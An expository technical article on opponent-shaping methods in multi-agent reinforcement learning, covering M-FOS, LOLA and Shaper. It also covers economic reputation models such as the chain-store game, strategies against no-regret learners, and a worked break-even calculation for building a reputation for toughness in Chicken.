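# Training agents across many episodes against a learning partner: when they learn to build a reputation, and whether it carries to new partners

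## The setup: many episodes, one objective, a partner that learns

Opponent shaping is a branch of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share an environment and learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most such agents treat the others as fixed parts of the environment and adjust their own behaviour to earn more reward. A shaping agent also takes into account that the others learn from its behaviour, so it can act now to steer their learning and benefit later. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) started this line of work with an agent that looks one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended the horizon to a long series of games against the same partner, and most later methods are variations on its algorithm, M-FOS.

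The literature calls this shaping, and describing it as reputation-building is an interpretation. An agent that gives up reward early so that its partner comes to expect something of it resembles a firm that honours an expensive guarantee to win future business. How far the resemblance goes depends on where the partner's expectations are stored and how long they last.

### The M-FOS loop

An *inner episode* is one play of the underlying game, which lasts T steps and then resets. A *meta-episode* is M inner episodes in a row against the same learning partner. Partners that learn from sampled play usually play B copies of each inner episode in parallel and average over them before updating, so B is the batch size. This notation comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024).

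The agent that learns to shape, the *shaper*, has two sets of parameters in M-FOS, and the algorithm is hard to follow until they are apart. Its inner policy, φ, picks moves in the game. For a repeated game with two actions this can be as small as five numbers: the probability of cooperating on the opening move, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous move. Its meta-policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and its output is the inner policy for the next inner episode. Write φ<sub>m</sub> for the shaper's inner policy in inner episode m, and ψ<sub>m</sub> for the partner's policy. After a single initialisation of θ, training repeats these steps:

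1. Sample a partner. Both players start the meta-episode with fresh policies, φ<sub>1</sub> and ψ<sub>1</sub>.
2. Reset the game and play one inner episode with φ<sub>m</sub> against ψ<sub>m</sub>.
3. The partner's own learning algorithm turns ψ<sub>m</sub> into ψ<sub>m+1</sub>.
4. The shaper's meta-policy outputs φ<sub>m+1</sub>.
5. Go back to step 2 until M inner episodes are over.
6. Only now does the optimiser change θ, so as to raise the shaper's total return over all M inner episodes. Then start again at step 1 with a new partner.

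Steps 3 and 4 both use inner episode m, so the shaper chooses its next policy before it has seen the partner's latest update. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes two possible inputs to the meta-policy at step 4, either the parameters of both players' policies or the record of past play, if that record reveals the policies well enough. Lu and colleagues used the parameters in small matrix games and past play in a larger grid game. The choice of input matters when judging a result, because few partners outside a laboratory expose their parameters.

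"Model-free" refers to step 6, where the optimiser needs no equation for how the partner learns. It tries meta-policies, observes the totals they earn and moves towards the better ones. Lu and colleagues did this with both a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO) and a genetic algorithm.

Later designs merge the two levels into one network. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) built Shaper, a single recurrent network that acts directly in the game and keeps its memory across inner episodes, clearing it only when the meta-episode ends. They call what the network remembers from the current inner episode *history*, and what it remembers across inner episodes *context*. Shaper still carries out step 4, but in a different form. Its weights stay fixed during the meta-episode, while its growing memory changes how it plays.

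In some games, an agent must be able to change how it plays between inner episodes. Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with the Good Shepherd on matching pennies, a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. The Good Shepherd trains one fixed policy with no memory of earlier play. It earned 0.0 per step, because a learning partner can always find a safe reply to a policy that never changes, while Shaper earned 0.9 out of a possible 1.

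The loop also works with language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, play games of 20 rounds. Each meta-episode had five inner episodes, run in five parallel copies. The partner updated its weights after each inner episode, and the shaper updated once at the end of the meta-episode. The shaper's memory was a line in its prompt with a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

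Papers in this area use the same letters for different things, which makes their settings easy to misread. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), which extended the loop to several partners at once, uses T for the number of meta-episodes in training, as Khan and colleagues do. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses different words as well.

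| Paper | One play of the game | Run of plays with one partner | Letter for M | Letter for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meulemans and colleagues | inner episode | meta-trajectory (B of them form a meta-episode) | M | T |
| Lu and colleagues | inner episode | meta-episode | T | K |
| Khan and colleagues | episode | trial | E | K |
| Souly and colleagues | episode | trial | E | none |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | episode | trial | E | T |
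| Lee and colleagues | match | lifetime | N | T |

### The objective, and the partner's update beside it

Let V(φ, ψ) be the shaper's expected return from one inner episode and W(φ, ψ) the partner's. The shaper's training objective adds up its inner returns over the whole meta-episode:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} V(\phi_m, \psi_m)\right]$$

The expectation averages over the partners that step 1 can draw and the randomness in play and learning. This is a *cross-episode objective*. Some implementations also apply an *outer discount*, a factor below 1 that gives each successive inner episode less weight.

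The usual partner is a *naive learner*. After each inner episode it takes one step uphill on its own return, with step size α:

$$\psi_{m+1} = \psi_m + \alpha \, \nabla_{\psi} W(\phi_m, \psi_m)$$

The shaper's policy φ<sub>m</sub> appears in that gradient only as a constant. The naive learner makes a small change to its own policy in the direction that would have earned more against the agent it has just met, as if that agent will play the same way again. The formula does not include inner episode m+1 or the possibility that the shaper will respond.

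The shaper's policy φ<sub>m</sub> affects its total return in two ways. It sets the return from the current inner episode, and through the partner's gradient it helps to set ψ<sub>m+1</sub>, which affects every later return. A policy that lowers the current return can still raise the total if it raises later returns by more. The return that the shaper gives up in the current inner episode to change the partner's later behaviour is its *investment*. An agent whose objective covers only one inner episode has no reason to invest in the next, and neither does a shaper in inner episode M, which is the last.

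Meulemans and colleagues point out that as long as the partners' learning algorithms stay constant, the partners and their learning are part of the shaper's environment, so standard single-agent methods apply. This condition fails when a partner is a second shaper whose own θ changes during training.

### The games and their payoffs

Three matrix games recur throughout the literature. In each, two players choose between two actions at the same time, and they usually repeat the game many times. The table gives the payoffs Lu and colleagues used, with the shaper's payoff first.

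| Game (actions) | Both choose the first action | Shaper first, partner second | Shaper second, partner first | Both choose the second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |
| Chicken (swerve, straight) | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, but two defectors get −2 each, while two cooperators get −1 each. Independent learners usually end in mutual defection, even when the game repeats and they could sustain cooperation. In Chicken, the best reply to a driver who will certainly go straight is to swerve, so each player gains if the other expects it to go straight. Both lose heavily if neither swerves. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the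 other's loss. Each player can guarantee itself an average of zero by choosing at random, and a shaper can earn more only by getting its partner to stop playing randomly.

For these games, Lu and colleagues calculated expected returns directly from the two policies instead of sampling moves, so their matrix-game results don't depend on T. M is 100. They also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a three-by-three grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players grab every coin they can, each has an expected return of zero. In this game, M and T are both 16.

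Other papers use different payoffs, which sometimes change the incentives. Meulemans and colleagues give the first player 1, −1, 2 and 0 for the four prisoner's dilemma outcomes, in the order of the table. These are the payoffs above with 2 points added to each, so the incentives are identical. Lee and colleagues use 3, 0, 5 and 1, which makes a different game because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Garcia Segura and colleagues give each player 1 point for mutual defection, so an average of 1 per round in their results means that cooperation has failed.

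The payoffs differ most in Chicken. Lee and colleagues set them at 3, 1, 4 and 0, which makes a crash only 1 point worse than giving way. Lu and colleagues make it 99 points worse. An agent that risks frequent collisions to show it won't yield may gain overall with the first set of payoffs but lose heavily with the second, so a finding about toughness in Chicken is hard to interpret without the payoff table.

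### Tit-for-tat, extortion and LOLA

*Tit-for-tat* is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates on the first move, then copies the other player's previous move. It is a simple example of how a policy can change a naive learner's gradient. Suppose the partner always defects, so both players end up getting −2 per move. If the partner cooperates once, it gets −3 on that move, losing 1 point. Tit-for-tat then cooperates on the next move, and the partner, defecting again, gets 0 instead of −2, gaining 2 points. Cooperating once therefore leaves the partner 1 point better off, so its next learning step moves it towards cooperation. Against an agent that always defects, the partner would lose 1 point by cooperating once and gain nothing afterwards.

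*Extortion* tilts this arrangement. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can impose a fixed linear relation between the two scores. Let P be the payoff for mutual defection. An extortionate strategy then enforces

$$s_{\text{extorter}} - P = \chi \,(s_{\text{partner}} - P)$$

whatever the partner does, with an extortion factor χ above 1. The partner can still raise its own score by cooperating, but each point it gains over mutual defection hands the extorter χ points.

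Press and Dyson work through an example in which a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. A strategy with χ = 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a partner that always cooperates, it averages about 3.73 and the partner about 1.91. The partner gets more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, but much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. With χ = 1, both players average the same payoff, and tit-for-tat is one such strategy.

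As the extortion factor χ grows, the partner's best score falls towards 1, the score for mutual defection, so the partner has less to gain by cooperating. A learner's incentive to move towards cooperation also weakens. In Press and Dyson's formula, the slope of its score in that direction, starting from full defection, is 3 at χ = 1, about 1.2 at χ = 3 and about 0.7 at χ = 5. In their simulations, partners that raised their own score in small steps always ended up cooperating fully, although Press and Dyson had no proof that every path leads there. By contrast, they note that a partner that understands the extorter could change its strategy may refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, in the hope of better terms. A naive learner treats the other player as fixed, so it has no reason to refuse. This helps to explain why shapers trained against naive learners, including M-FOS, tend to arrive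 at extortion.

*LOLA*, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, is the method of Foerster and colleagues. An ordinary learner improves V(φ, ψ), its return against the partner as it stands. A LOLA agent improves its return against the partner as it will be after one naive step:

$$V(\phi, \psi + \Delta\psi), \qquad \Delta\psi = \eta\, \nabla_{\psi} W(\phi, \psi)$$

where η is the partner's step size. For small steps this is roughly V(φ, ψ) plus a second term, the partner's step multiplied by the effect of that step on the LOLA agent's return. Because Δψ depends on φ, the agent can differentiate through the partner's update and find out how to make the step more favourable to itself. Two LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learn to play something close to tit-for-tat.

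LOLA requires the partner's parameters and payoffs, or estimates of them, and assumes that the partner learns naively even when the partner is another LOLA agent. It also accounts for only about one step of the partner's learning. If an early sacrifice raises reward only after thirty partner updates, one-step LOLA does not count that gain, whereas a cross-episode objective with M = 100 counts it in full.

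### Where a partner's expectations sit

An agent's *standing* is what a partner has learned to expect of it. Standing can be stored in the partner's parameters, in the partner's memory, or in a record that third parties can read, and how long it lasts depends on where it is stored.

In standard M-FOS, the shaper's standing exists only in the partner's parameters, ψ, and no part of ψ is labelled as an opinion of the shaper. The naive learner adapts its policy to how the shaper has been playing, and an observer can infer its expectation from that policy. For example, a partner that keeps cooperating behaves as if cooperation will continue to be rewarded. When training returns to step 1 and samples a new partner, ψ is reset, which erases the shaper's standing. The shaper keeps θ, its learned way of treating partners. A shaper that does well against a new partner has therefore rebuilt its standing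 from nothing.

When a partner learns through its memory of the current episode rather than through weight updates, a reputation takes effect sooner but lasts only until the episode ends. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models, networks that condition each move on everything so far in the episode, to play prisoner's dilemmas of 100 steps. Half of each model's episodes were against randomly drawn fixed strategies, so it had to infer from the opening moves what kind of player it faced and adapt within the episode. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model against the fixed strategies alone, froze its weights, and then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen model. It could influence the model only through the model's memory of the current episode, so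 it both shaped the model's behavior and benefited from doing so within a single inner episode, with no need for a cross-episode objective.

A partner can also store an agent's reputation in both its weights and its recurrent memory. The naive learners of Souly and colleagues update their weights after every inner episode and keep their memory between episodes. Khan and colleagues clear the partner's memory at the start of each inner episode, so only the weights carry anything forward. The two designs look almost the same in outline, so an experimenter who wants to know what a shaper has changed in its partner should check which one is in use.

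A record that outsiders can read, such as a seller's ratings or a borrower's credit history, is the nearest thing to reputation in the everyday sense, but none of the training loops described here has one. Souly and colleagues come closest, because several naive learners share a game with the shaper and all update from the same play. But these learners are all participants, not outsiders, and they start afresh in the next meta-episode. Weis and colleagues give their agents no identifiers, so an agent could not look up a stranger's past even if someone had recorded it. For the shaper's reputation to last beyond one partner, a designer would have to give the shaper a persistent identity and let new partners read its history before they decide how to play.

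## Working out whether the horizon is long enough for an investment to pay

Whether an investment is worthwhile depends on whether enough inner episodes remain for the agent to recover the reward it gave up. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s with firms in place of learning agents, and their models give exact horizons. These models assume that opponents reason about the firm's motives, which a naive learner doesn't do, so only some of the results apply to training.

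### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store that holds a monopoly in N towns. In each town in turn, a different local competitor decides whether to enter the market, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give the game these payoffs, with a above 1 and b between 0 and 1:

| Outcome in one town | Chain store | Entrant |
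|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | a | 0 |
| Entrant enters, store shares the market | 0 | b |
| Entrant enters, store starts a price war | −1 | b − 1 |

The store loses 1 point by fighting the first entrant and gains a for each later competitor that this scares off. Selten showed that the store still never fights if all the players are rational and know that the others are. In the last town the store has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market, and the entrant, foreseeing this, enters. In the second-to-last town a fight cannot change what will happen in the last, so the store shares there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a lecture at MIT, points out how odd it is that, under this theory, entrant 101 should still expect no resistance after the store has fought 100 entrants in a row.

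Kreps and Wilson removed the paradox by making the entrants slightly unsure of the store's preferences. Suppose the entrants think there is a probability μ that the store is "tough", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing. An ordinary store can now gain by fighting, because a tough store would also fight, while sharing even once proves that the store is ordinary. Kreps and Wilson numbered the entrants backwards, so that entrant 1 is the last, and found that entrant n stays out whenever the probability of toughness is above b<sup>n</sup>. This threshold is tiny when many towns remain and rises as the end approaches.

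With b = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and 100 entrants, the first 97 stay out and only the last three may enter. Nobody learns anything about the store while entrants stay away, so the probability of toughness remains at 0.1 until the threshold overtakes it:

| Entrants left | Threshold b<sup>n</sup> | Chance of a price war if this one enters | Entrant's expected payoff from entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 1 | −0.5 |
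| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.4 | +0.1 |

The 0.4 in the last row is the total chance of a fight, since a tough store always fights and an ordinary store at this stage fights one time in three. If entrant 3 meets a price war, the probability that the store is tough rises from 0.1 to 0.25, which leaves entrant 2 indifferent between entering and staying out. An ordinary store expects to earn 97a over the whole game, all of it from the first 97 towns. A thousand extra towns would each add a monopoly profit without changing the last three. The prior matters little, since even if the entrants put the chance of toughness at only 1 in 1,000, the same rule keeps them out until nine remain.

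Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern under different assumptions. In their model, entrants suspect that the firm may be following a fixed rule, either always fighting or always sharing the market, and firms differ in how much a price war costs them. They proved that a firm willing to fight with a given number of markets left is also willing to fight with more left. A reputation is worth more, and a firm will accept larger losses for one, when the horizon is longer or the discount factor is higher.

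But a long horizon cannot make up for heavy discounting. Suppose the store weights each town's payoff by γ relative to the town before it. One price war costs 1 now and can earn at most aγ + aγ² + … = aγ/(1 − γ) later. This exceeds 1 only if γ is above 1/(a + 1), the same threshold that Kreps and Wilson give. Below that threshold, an ordinary store shares with the first entrant no matter how many towns remain.

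### What patience guarantees, and why reputations fade

The chain-store result depends on what kind of unusual store the entrants think they might face. A small chance that the store always shares the market would deter nobody. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a guarantee that holds even when such details are uncertain. A long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom cares about only one round. The *Stackelberg action* is the one the long-lived player would most like to commit to publicly, given that the opponent then makes its best reply. If the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always takes this action, a patient enough player earns close to the Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium.

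The proof, as Wolitzky presents it, counts surprises. Suppose the player always takes the Stackelberg action. Whenever the opponents had given that action a probability below some level q, seeing it makes them raise their probability for the committed type by a factor of more than 1/q. A probability that starts at μ and cannot go above 1 has room for only a limited number of such jumps:

$$K \le \frac{\log \mu}{\log q}$$

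In all other rounds, the opponents already think the action likely enough to make their best reply to it. For the chain store with b = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, q is 0.5 and K is at most 3. In the worst case, the three price wars come first. With a = 2, the store's discounted average payoff per town is then at least 2γ³ − (1 − γ³). This lower bound is 1.91 at γ = 0.99, close to the Stackelberg payoff of 2, but only 1.19 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 it is negative, so it guarantees less than the store could get by always sharing.

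These bounds assume, as reputation models often do, that play continues long enough for the surprises to happen. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which a player's actions can end the relationship. In such games, the expected number of rounds may be smaller than the number of surprises a reputation requires. In a training loop, if the meta-episode stops with constant probability h after each inner episode, the effect on expected return is the same as multiplying the outer discount by 1 − h.

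Reputations can also wear away when opponents see only a noisy signal of what the long-lived player did. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that the reputation then eventually disappears unless the behaviour behind it would be an equilibrium of the one-shot game. After a long run of good behaviour, opponents are nearly certain what to expect and attribute a single bad signal to noise. The player can therefore take a small advantage with almost no damage to its reputation, and keeps doing so. Over time, these deviations add up and reveal that the player was never committed.

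A reputation can eventually fade without violating Levine and Fudenberg's bound, because they calculate payoffs from the start of the game. With discount factor γ, roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) rounds determine most of that payoff, and the reputation can last through those rounds and fade afterwards. Wolitzky describes two ways to change the model so that reputations last. The player's type can have a small chance of being redrawn each round, or opponents can have short memories. In one model with short memories, the player exploits its opponents whenever its visible record is clean, trust slowly recovers, and the cycle repeats.

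### How far a naive learner resembles an entrant

Each updated version of a naive learner is much like a new entrant, in that it responds to past play and looks no further ahead than the current inner episode. The shaper faces one partner many times rather than a series of different ones, but this doesn't matter, because Kreps and Wilson found that their equilibrium stays the same when a single entrant has N chances to enter.

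The partner's short-sightedness is essential, though, because a patient opponent may suspect that the player will behave well only until the opponent gives way, and past good behaviour can't disprove that. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson give both sides a reputation to protect. This leads to a long contest, much like Chicken, in which each side usually holds out for one more round and both almost certainly lose money at first. Two shapers playing each other are closer to this case than to the chain store.

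A naive learner also differs from an entrant in why it responds. An entrant stays out because of what it believes about the store, while a naive learner has no such belief and only follows the gradient of its own return. The shaper therefore doesn't need its partner to suspect that it is a "tough type", and Selten's backward argument doesn't apply, because the learner never thinks about the last inner episode. But the shaper has to take some losses to get its partner to yield. In the chain-store equilibrium, the prospect of a price war is enough to keep the first 97 entrants out, so the store never has to fight them. In Chicken, a naive learner moves away from going straight only after the shaper has gone straight against it, and some of those meetings end in crashes.

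A reputation can also be recovered with a naive learner, unlike in the chain-store game, where sharing once destroys the store's reputation for good. One concession moves the learner's policy one step, and later behaviour can move it back. The size of the steps depends on the payoffs. Under the Chicken payoffs of Lu and colleagues, swerving earns the learner 99 points more than going straight if the shaper goes straight, and 1 point less if the shaper swerves. Starting from the same policy, an inner episode in which the shaper goes straight therefore pushes the learner towards swerving 99 times as hard as one in which the shaper swerves pushes it back. The shaper takes large losses to build a reputation for toughness in this game, but the reputation is durable. With a smaller crash penalty, the two pushes would be closer to equal.

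### Playing against a learner that keeps its regret low

Research on *no-regret learners* is closer to the training setup because it assumes learning rules instead of beliefs. A learner's regret is the gap between what it earned and what its best single action would have earned over the same rounds. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that, under mild conditions, an opponent who plans ahead (the optimiser) can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff per round against such a learner. As *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out, the optimiser can do this by playing its Stackelberg strategy every round and waiting for the learner to adapt. In Chicken, that means always going straight, and the payoff is +1.

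Deng and colleagues also found cases where the optimiser can do no better than that in the long run. One is when the learner has only two actions, as in one-shot Chicken. Another is when the learner has no *swap regret*, meaning it would not have gained by switching from one action to another in every round where it chose the first. The two-action result doesn't extend to the repeated games that Lu and colleagues used, because the five numbers in a learner's policy there allow 32 deterministic policies.

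With three or more actions, an optimiser can sometimes earn more by changing its behaviour partway through. Deng and colleagues give an example with these payoffs, the optimiser's first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, +1 | +2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg payoff is 0, but it can average about 1 per round against a *mean-based* learner, one that favours whichever action has the best total so far. To do this, it plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left and the optimiser earns about 0 per round, while the running total for Middle falls by 1 each round. After the switch, Middle would be the learner's best reply, but its total is so low that it needs the whole second half to recover. The learner plays Right instead, and the optimiser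 earns about 2 per round. The first half is an investment in the learner's record, and its benefit runs out just as the game ends.

In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, however, the optimiser's average return against a no-regret learner cannot stay above the value of the game. Matching pennies has a value of zero, yet the Shaper agent of Khan and colleagues earned 0.9 per step, probably because a learner with a fixed step size need not have low regret. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) analyses a surplus that comes from the learner's delay in responding to changes of play. This surplus grows with the step size multiplied by the number of rounds, so with a fixed step size it is a constant amount per round for as long as play continues.

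Finding the best plan is a harder problem. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come within a fixed loss per round of the best plan in every game, even if it knows the payoffs and the learner's exact update rule. The proof uses games with many actions, so it doesn't rule out good solutions in games with few actions. If a trained shaper fails to invest, the investment may be unprofitable, or the optimiser may have missed a profitable plan because good plans can be hard to find.

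Adding learners weakens the guarantee. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with one optimiser and two no-regret learners in which the optimiser earns less than its Stackelberg payoff. A calculation for one partner may therefore be too optimistic for a shaper that faces several at once.

All these guarantees concern long-run averages, in which any fixed loss at the start becomes negligible. Over tens of inner episodes, that loss can determine whether the investment is worthwhile.

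### A break-even calculation in Chicken

The figures in this example are invented to show the method, apart from the payoffs, which are those of Lu and colleagues. If the shaper always swerves, the learner comes to go straight, and the shaper earns −1 per inner episode. Suppose that when the shaper always goes straight, the learner swerves with probability 0.5 in the first inner episode, then 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99, and always from the fifth onwards. If p is the probability that the learner swerves, standing firm earns

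$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-100) = 101p - 100$$

| Inner episode | p | Standing firm earns | Gain over conceding | Running total of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −49.5 | −48.5 | −48.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −9.1 | −8.1 | −56.6 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −2.03 | −1.03 | −57.63 |
| 4 | 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.99 | −56.64 |
| 5 and later | 1 | +1 | +2 | rises by 2 each time |

After four inner episodes the shaper is 56.64 points behind. It then gains 2 points per inner episode, so it needs 56.64 / 2 = 28.32 more, which rounds up to 29. The investment therefore breaks even in inner episode 33, when the running total rises from −0.64 to +1.36. Over M = 100 inner episodes, standing firm ends about 135 points ahead.

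An outer discount γ multiplies the gain in inner episode m by γ<sup>m−1</sup>. At γ = 0.99, the discounted gains from the first four inner episodes add up to −56.57. The running total is −0.96 after 38 inner episodes and +0.41 after 39, so discounting moves break-even from inner episode 33 to 39.

At γ = 0.9 the investment never pays. The first four inner episodes add up to −55.90, and all the later gains together, even with an infinite horizon, are worth only

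$$2 \times \frac{0.9^4}{1 - 0.9} = 13.12$$

A longer meta-episode helps only when γ is above about 0.969. This is the same kind of limit as the 1/(a + 1) threshold in the chain-store game, but much stricter, because the initial loss here is so large compared with the gain per inner episode.

The shaper's initial shortfall can also be measured as the gap between its return and its Stackelberg payoff, which *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) calls *Stackelberg regret*. Here the Stackelberg payoff is +1 per inner episode. The shortfall of 64.64 points comes entirely from the first four inner episodes, so it is the same however long the meta-episode lasts.

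Some assumptions matter far more than others. The baseline of −1 slightly understates what conceding earns, because a learner that starts at 0.5 would not go straight every time at first. If it learned to go straight as fast as it learns to swerve in the table, conceding would earn 0.64 points more in total, but break-even would still come at 33.

The speed of learning has a much bigger effect. If the learner took ten inner episodes over each of the first four stages, the shaper would be 566 points behind before the learner always swerved, and break-even would come at inner episode 324. The learner in the table also covers the last stretch to certainty faster than a typical gradient learner would. Suppose the learner's probability of swerving is the output of a sigmoid, which flattens out near 0 and 1, and its gradient steps are large enough to raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 after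 the first inner episode. Later steps raise it by less and less, and break-even comes at about inner episode 50.

Even a little random behaviour by the learner can stop the investment from paying. Standing firm beats conceding only when 101p − 100 is above −1, so p must be above 99/101, or about 0.98. If the learner explores by going straight 2% of the time, standing firm is worse than conceding at any horizon, however well trained the learner is. If it explores 1% of the time, standing firm breaks even at inner episode 62. Under the milder Chicken payoffs of Lee and colleagues, standing firm earns 2 points in the first inner episode against the same learner, while conceding settles at 1. Standing firm there involves no initial loss relative to conceding, so a shaper that does it has not shown that it can invest.

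A designer can replace the invented probabilities with measured ones before training a shaper. This involves running fresh partners against two fixed policies, one that always stands firm and one that always concedes. The designer then subtracts the conceding policy's return from the firm policy's in each inner episode and keeps a running total. The break-even horizon for standing firm is the inner episode at which that total turns positive. A shaper may need a shorter horizon, since it can look for a way to change the same partner that gives up less return.

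### What should happen in the last episodes

The number of inner episodes left also determines when a shaper should stop investing. With the probabilities in the table and no outer discount, starting to stand firm against a learner at 0.5 is worthwhile only if at least 33 inner episodes remain. The minimum falls to eight for a learner already at 0.9 and three for one at 0.97. If the partner lost what it had learned with 20 inner episodes left, the shaper should concede for the rest of the meta-episode.

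In the last inner episode, the shaper has nothing left to invest in, so it should play its best reply to the partner's current policy. This doesn't always change its behavior. In Chicken, the best reply to a learner that has learned to swerve is to keep going straight, so the final inner episode looks like the one before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply depends on how the partner responds to defection. Against a partner that cooperates unconditionally, the shaper should defect throughout, which earns 0 per move instead of −1. Against one that plays tit-for-tat, it should cooperate until the final move, because an earlier defection gains 1 point once and then loses 1 on every later move while the shaper keeps defecting.

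Exploitation may begin before the last inner episode. A slow learner keeps cooperating for several updates after the shaper starts exploiting it, so the shaper can start earlier and lose little. In Deng and colleagues' example, the shaper starts halfway through the game. With naive learners, the length of the final phase should depend on how fast they learn, whereas in the chain-store game it depends on the entrants' prior and payoffs.

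The prediction applies only to a shaper that can change its behaviour between inner episodes and tell how many remain, for example by counting them in memory. M must also be fixed, because if the meta-episode ends at random with the same probability after every inner episode, the shaper can't tell which one will be the last. Under these conditions, a shaper retrained with a different M should change its behaviour at roughly the same distance from the end. If a shaper trained with M = 50 turns on its partner in inner episode 48, one trained with M = 100 should do so in about episode 98.

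## Setting the length, the discount and the resets

The break-even calculation gives the shortest meta-episode in which an investment can be worthwhile. The designer must then choose how much longer to make the meta-episode and how much weight to give later inner episodes. The designer also chooses what the shaper remembers after a reset, whether it can tell how many inner episodes remain, and whether it keeps the same partner. Any of these choices can remove the shaper's incentive or ability to invest, even if the game itself stays the same.

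### How many inner episodes

In the table below, M ranges from 5 to 500. The rows cover M-FOS, Shaper, COALA-PG (Meulemans and colleagues), ShapeLLM (Garcia Segura and colleagues) and Meta-MAPG, an older method that learns only an agent's starting parameters. CleanUp-lite is a small grid game in which two players collect apples, which grow faster when someone has cleaned a nearby river.

| Method and source | Game | Inner episodes (M) | Moves in each (T) |
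|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, Lu and colleagues | Matrix games | 100 | none sampled |
| M-FOS, Lu and colleagues | Coin Game | 16 | 16 |
| COALA-PG, Meulemans and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 10 |
| COALA-PG, Meulemans and colleagues | CleanUp-lite, naive partners only | 100 | 64 |
| COALA-PG, Meulemans and colleagues | CleanUp-lite, mixed pool | 5 | 64 |
| ShapeLLM, Garcia Segura and colleagues | Matrix games | 5 | 20 |
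| Shaper, Khan and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 |
| Shaper, Khan and colleagues | Grid versions of matrix games | 500 | 128 |
| Meta-MAPG, as reported by Lu and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | not given |

These numbers are not directly comparable, because M counts the partner's updates, which vary in size. Lu and colleagues' naive learner takes steps of size 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, while Meulemans and colleagues use a step size of 5 in the same game when they calculate returns exactly. If the gradients are similar, 20 of the larger steps change a partner about as much as 100 of the smaller ones. Many of the other partners in the table are neural networks with different optimisers, so even their step sizes can't be compared.

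Partners also differ in where they start. Garcia Segura and colleagues initialise both players at the start of training and describe no reset between meta-episodes. If the partner keeps its weights, it goes through far more than five updates, and the shaper's reputation carries over from one meta-episode to the next. But the shaper's objective covers only five inner episodes, so it leaves out any later effect on what the partner does.

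The 7 for Meta-MAPG is a technical limit. Lu and colleagues found that the method didn't scale beyond it in the prisoner's dilemma, so they built a variant with exact gradients to compare with M-FOS at M = 100.

The two CleanUp-lite settings use the same game and method, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the runs also differ in partners, batch size and optimiser. In the mixed pool, a quarter of the shaper's partners are other shapers, and the naive learners begin each meta-episode as copies of the shapers, because a beginner would need too many updates to become competent. The number of updates differs too. One update of the shaper uses about 105 million moves with M = 100 and about 10.5 million with M = 5. Meulemans and colleagues ran 3,000 updates in the first case and 30,000 in the second, so each shaper played about 315 billion moves in total. With a fixed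 budget, a longer horizon leaves the shaper fewer updates to learn how to use it.

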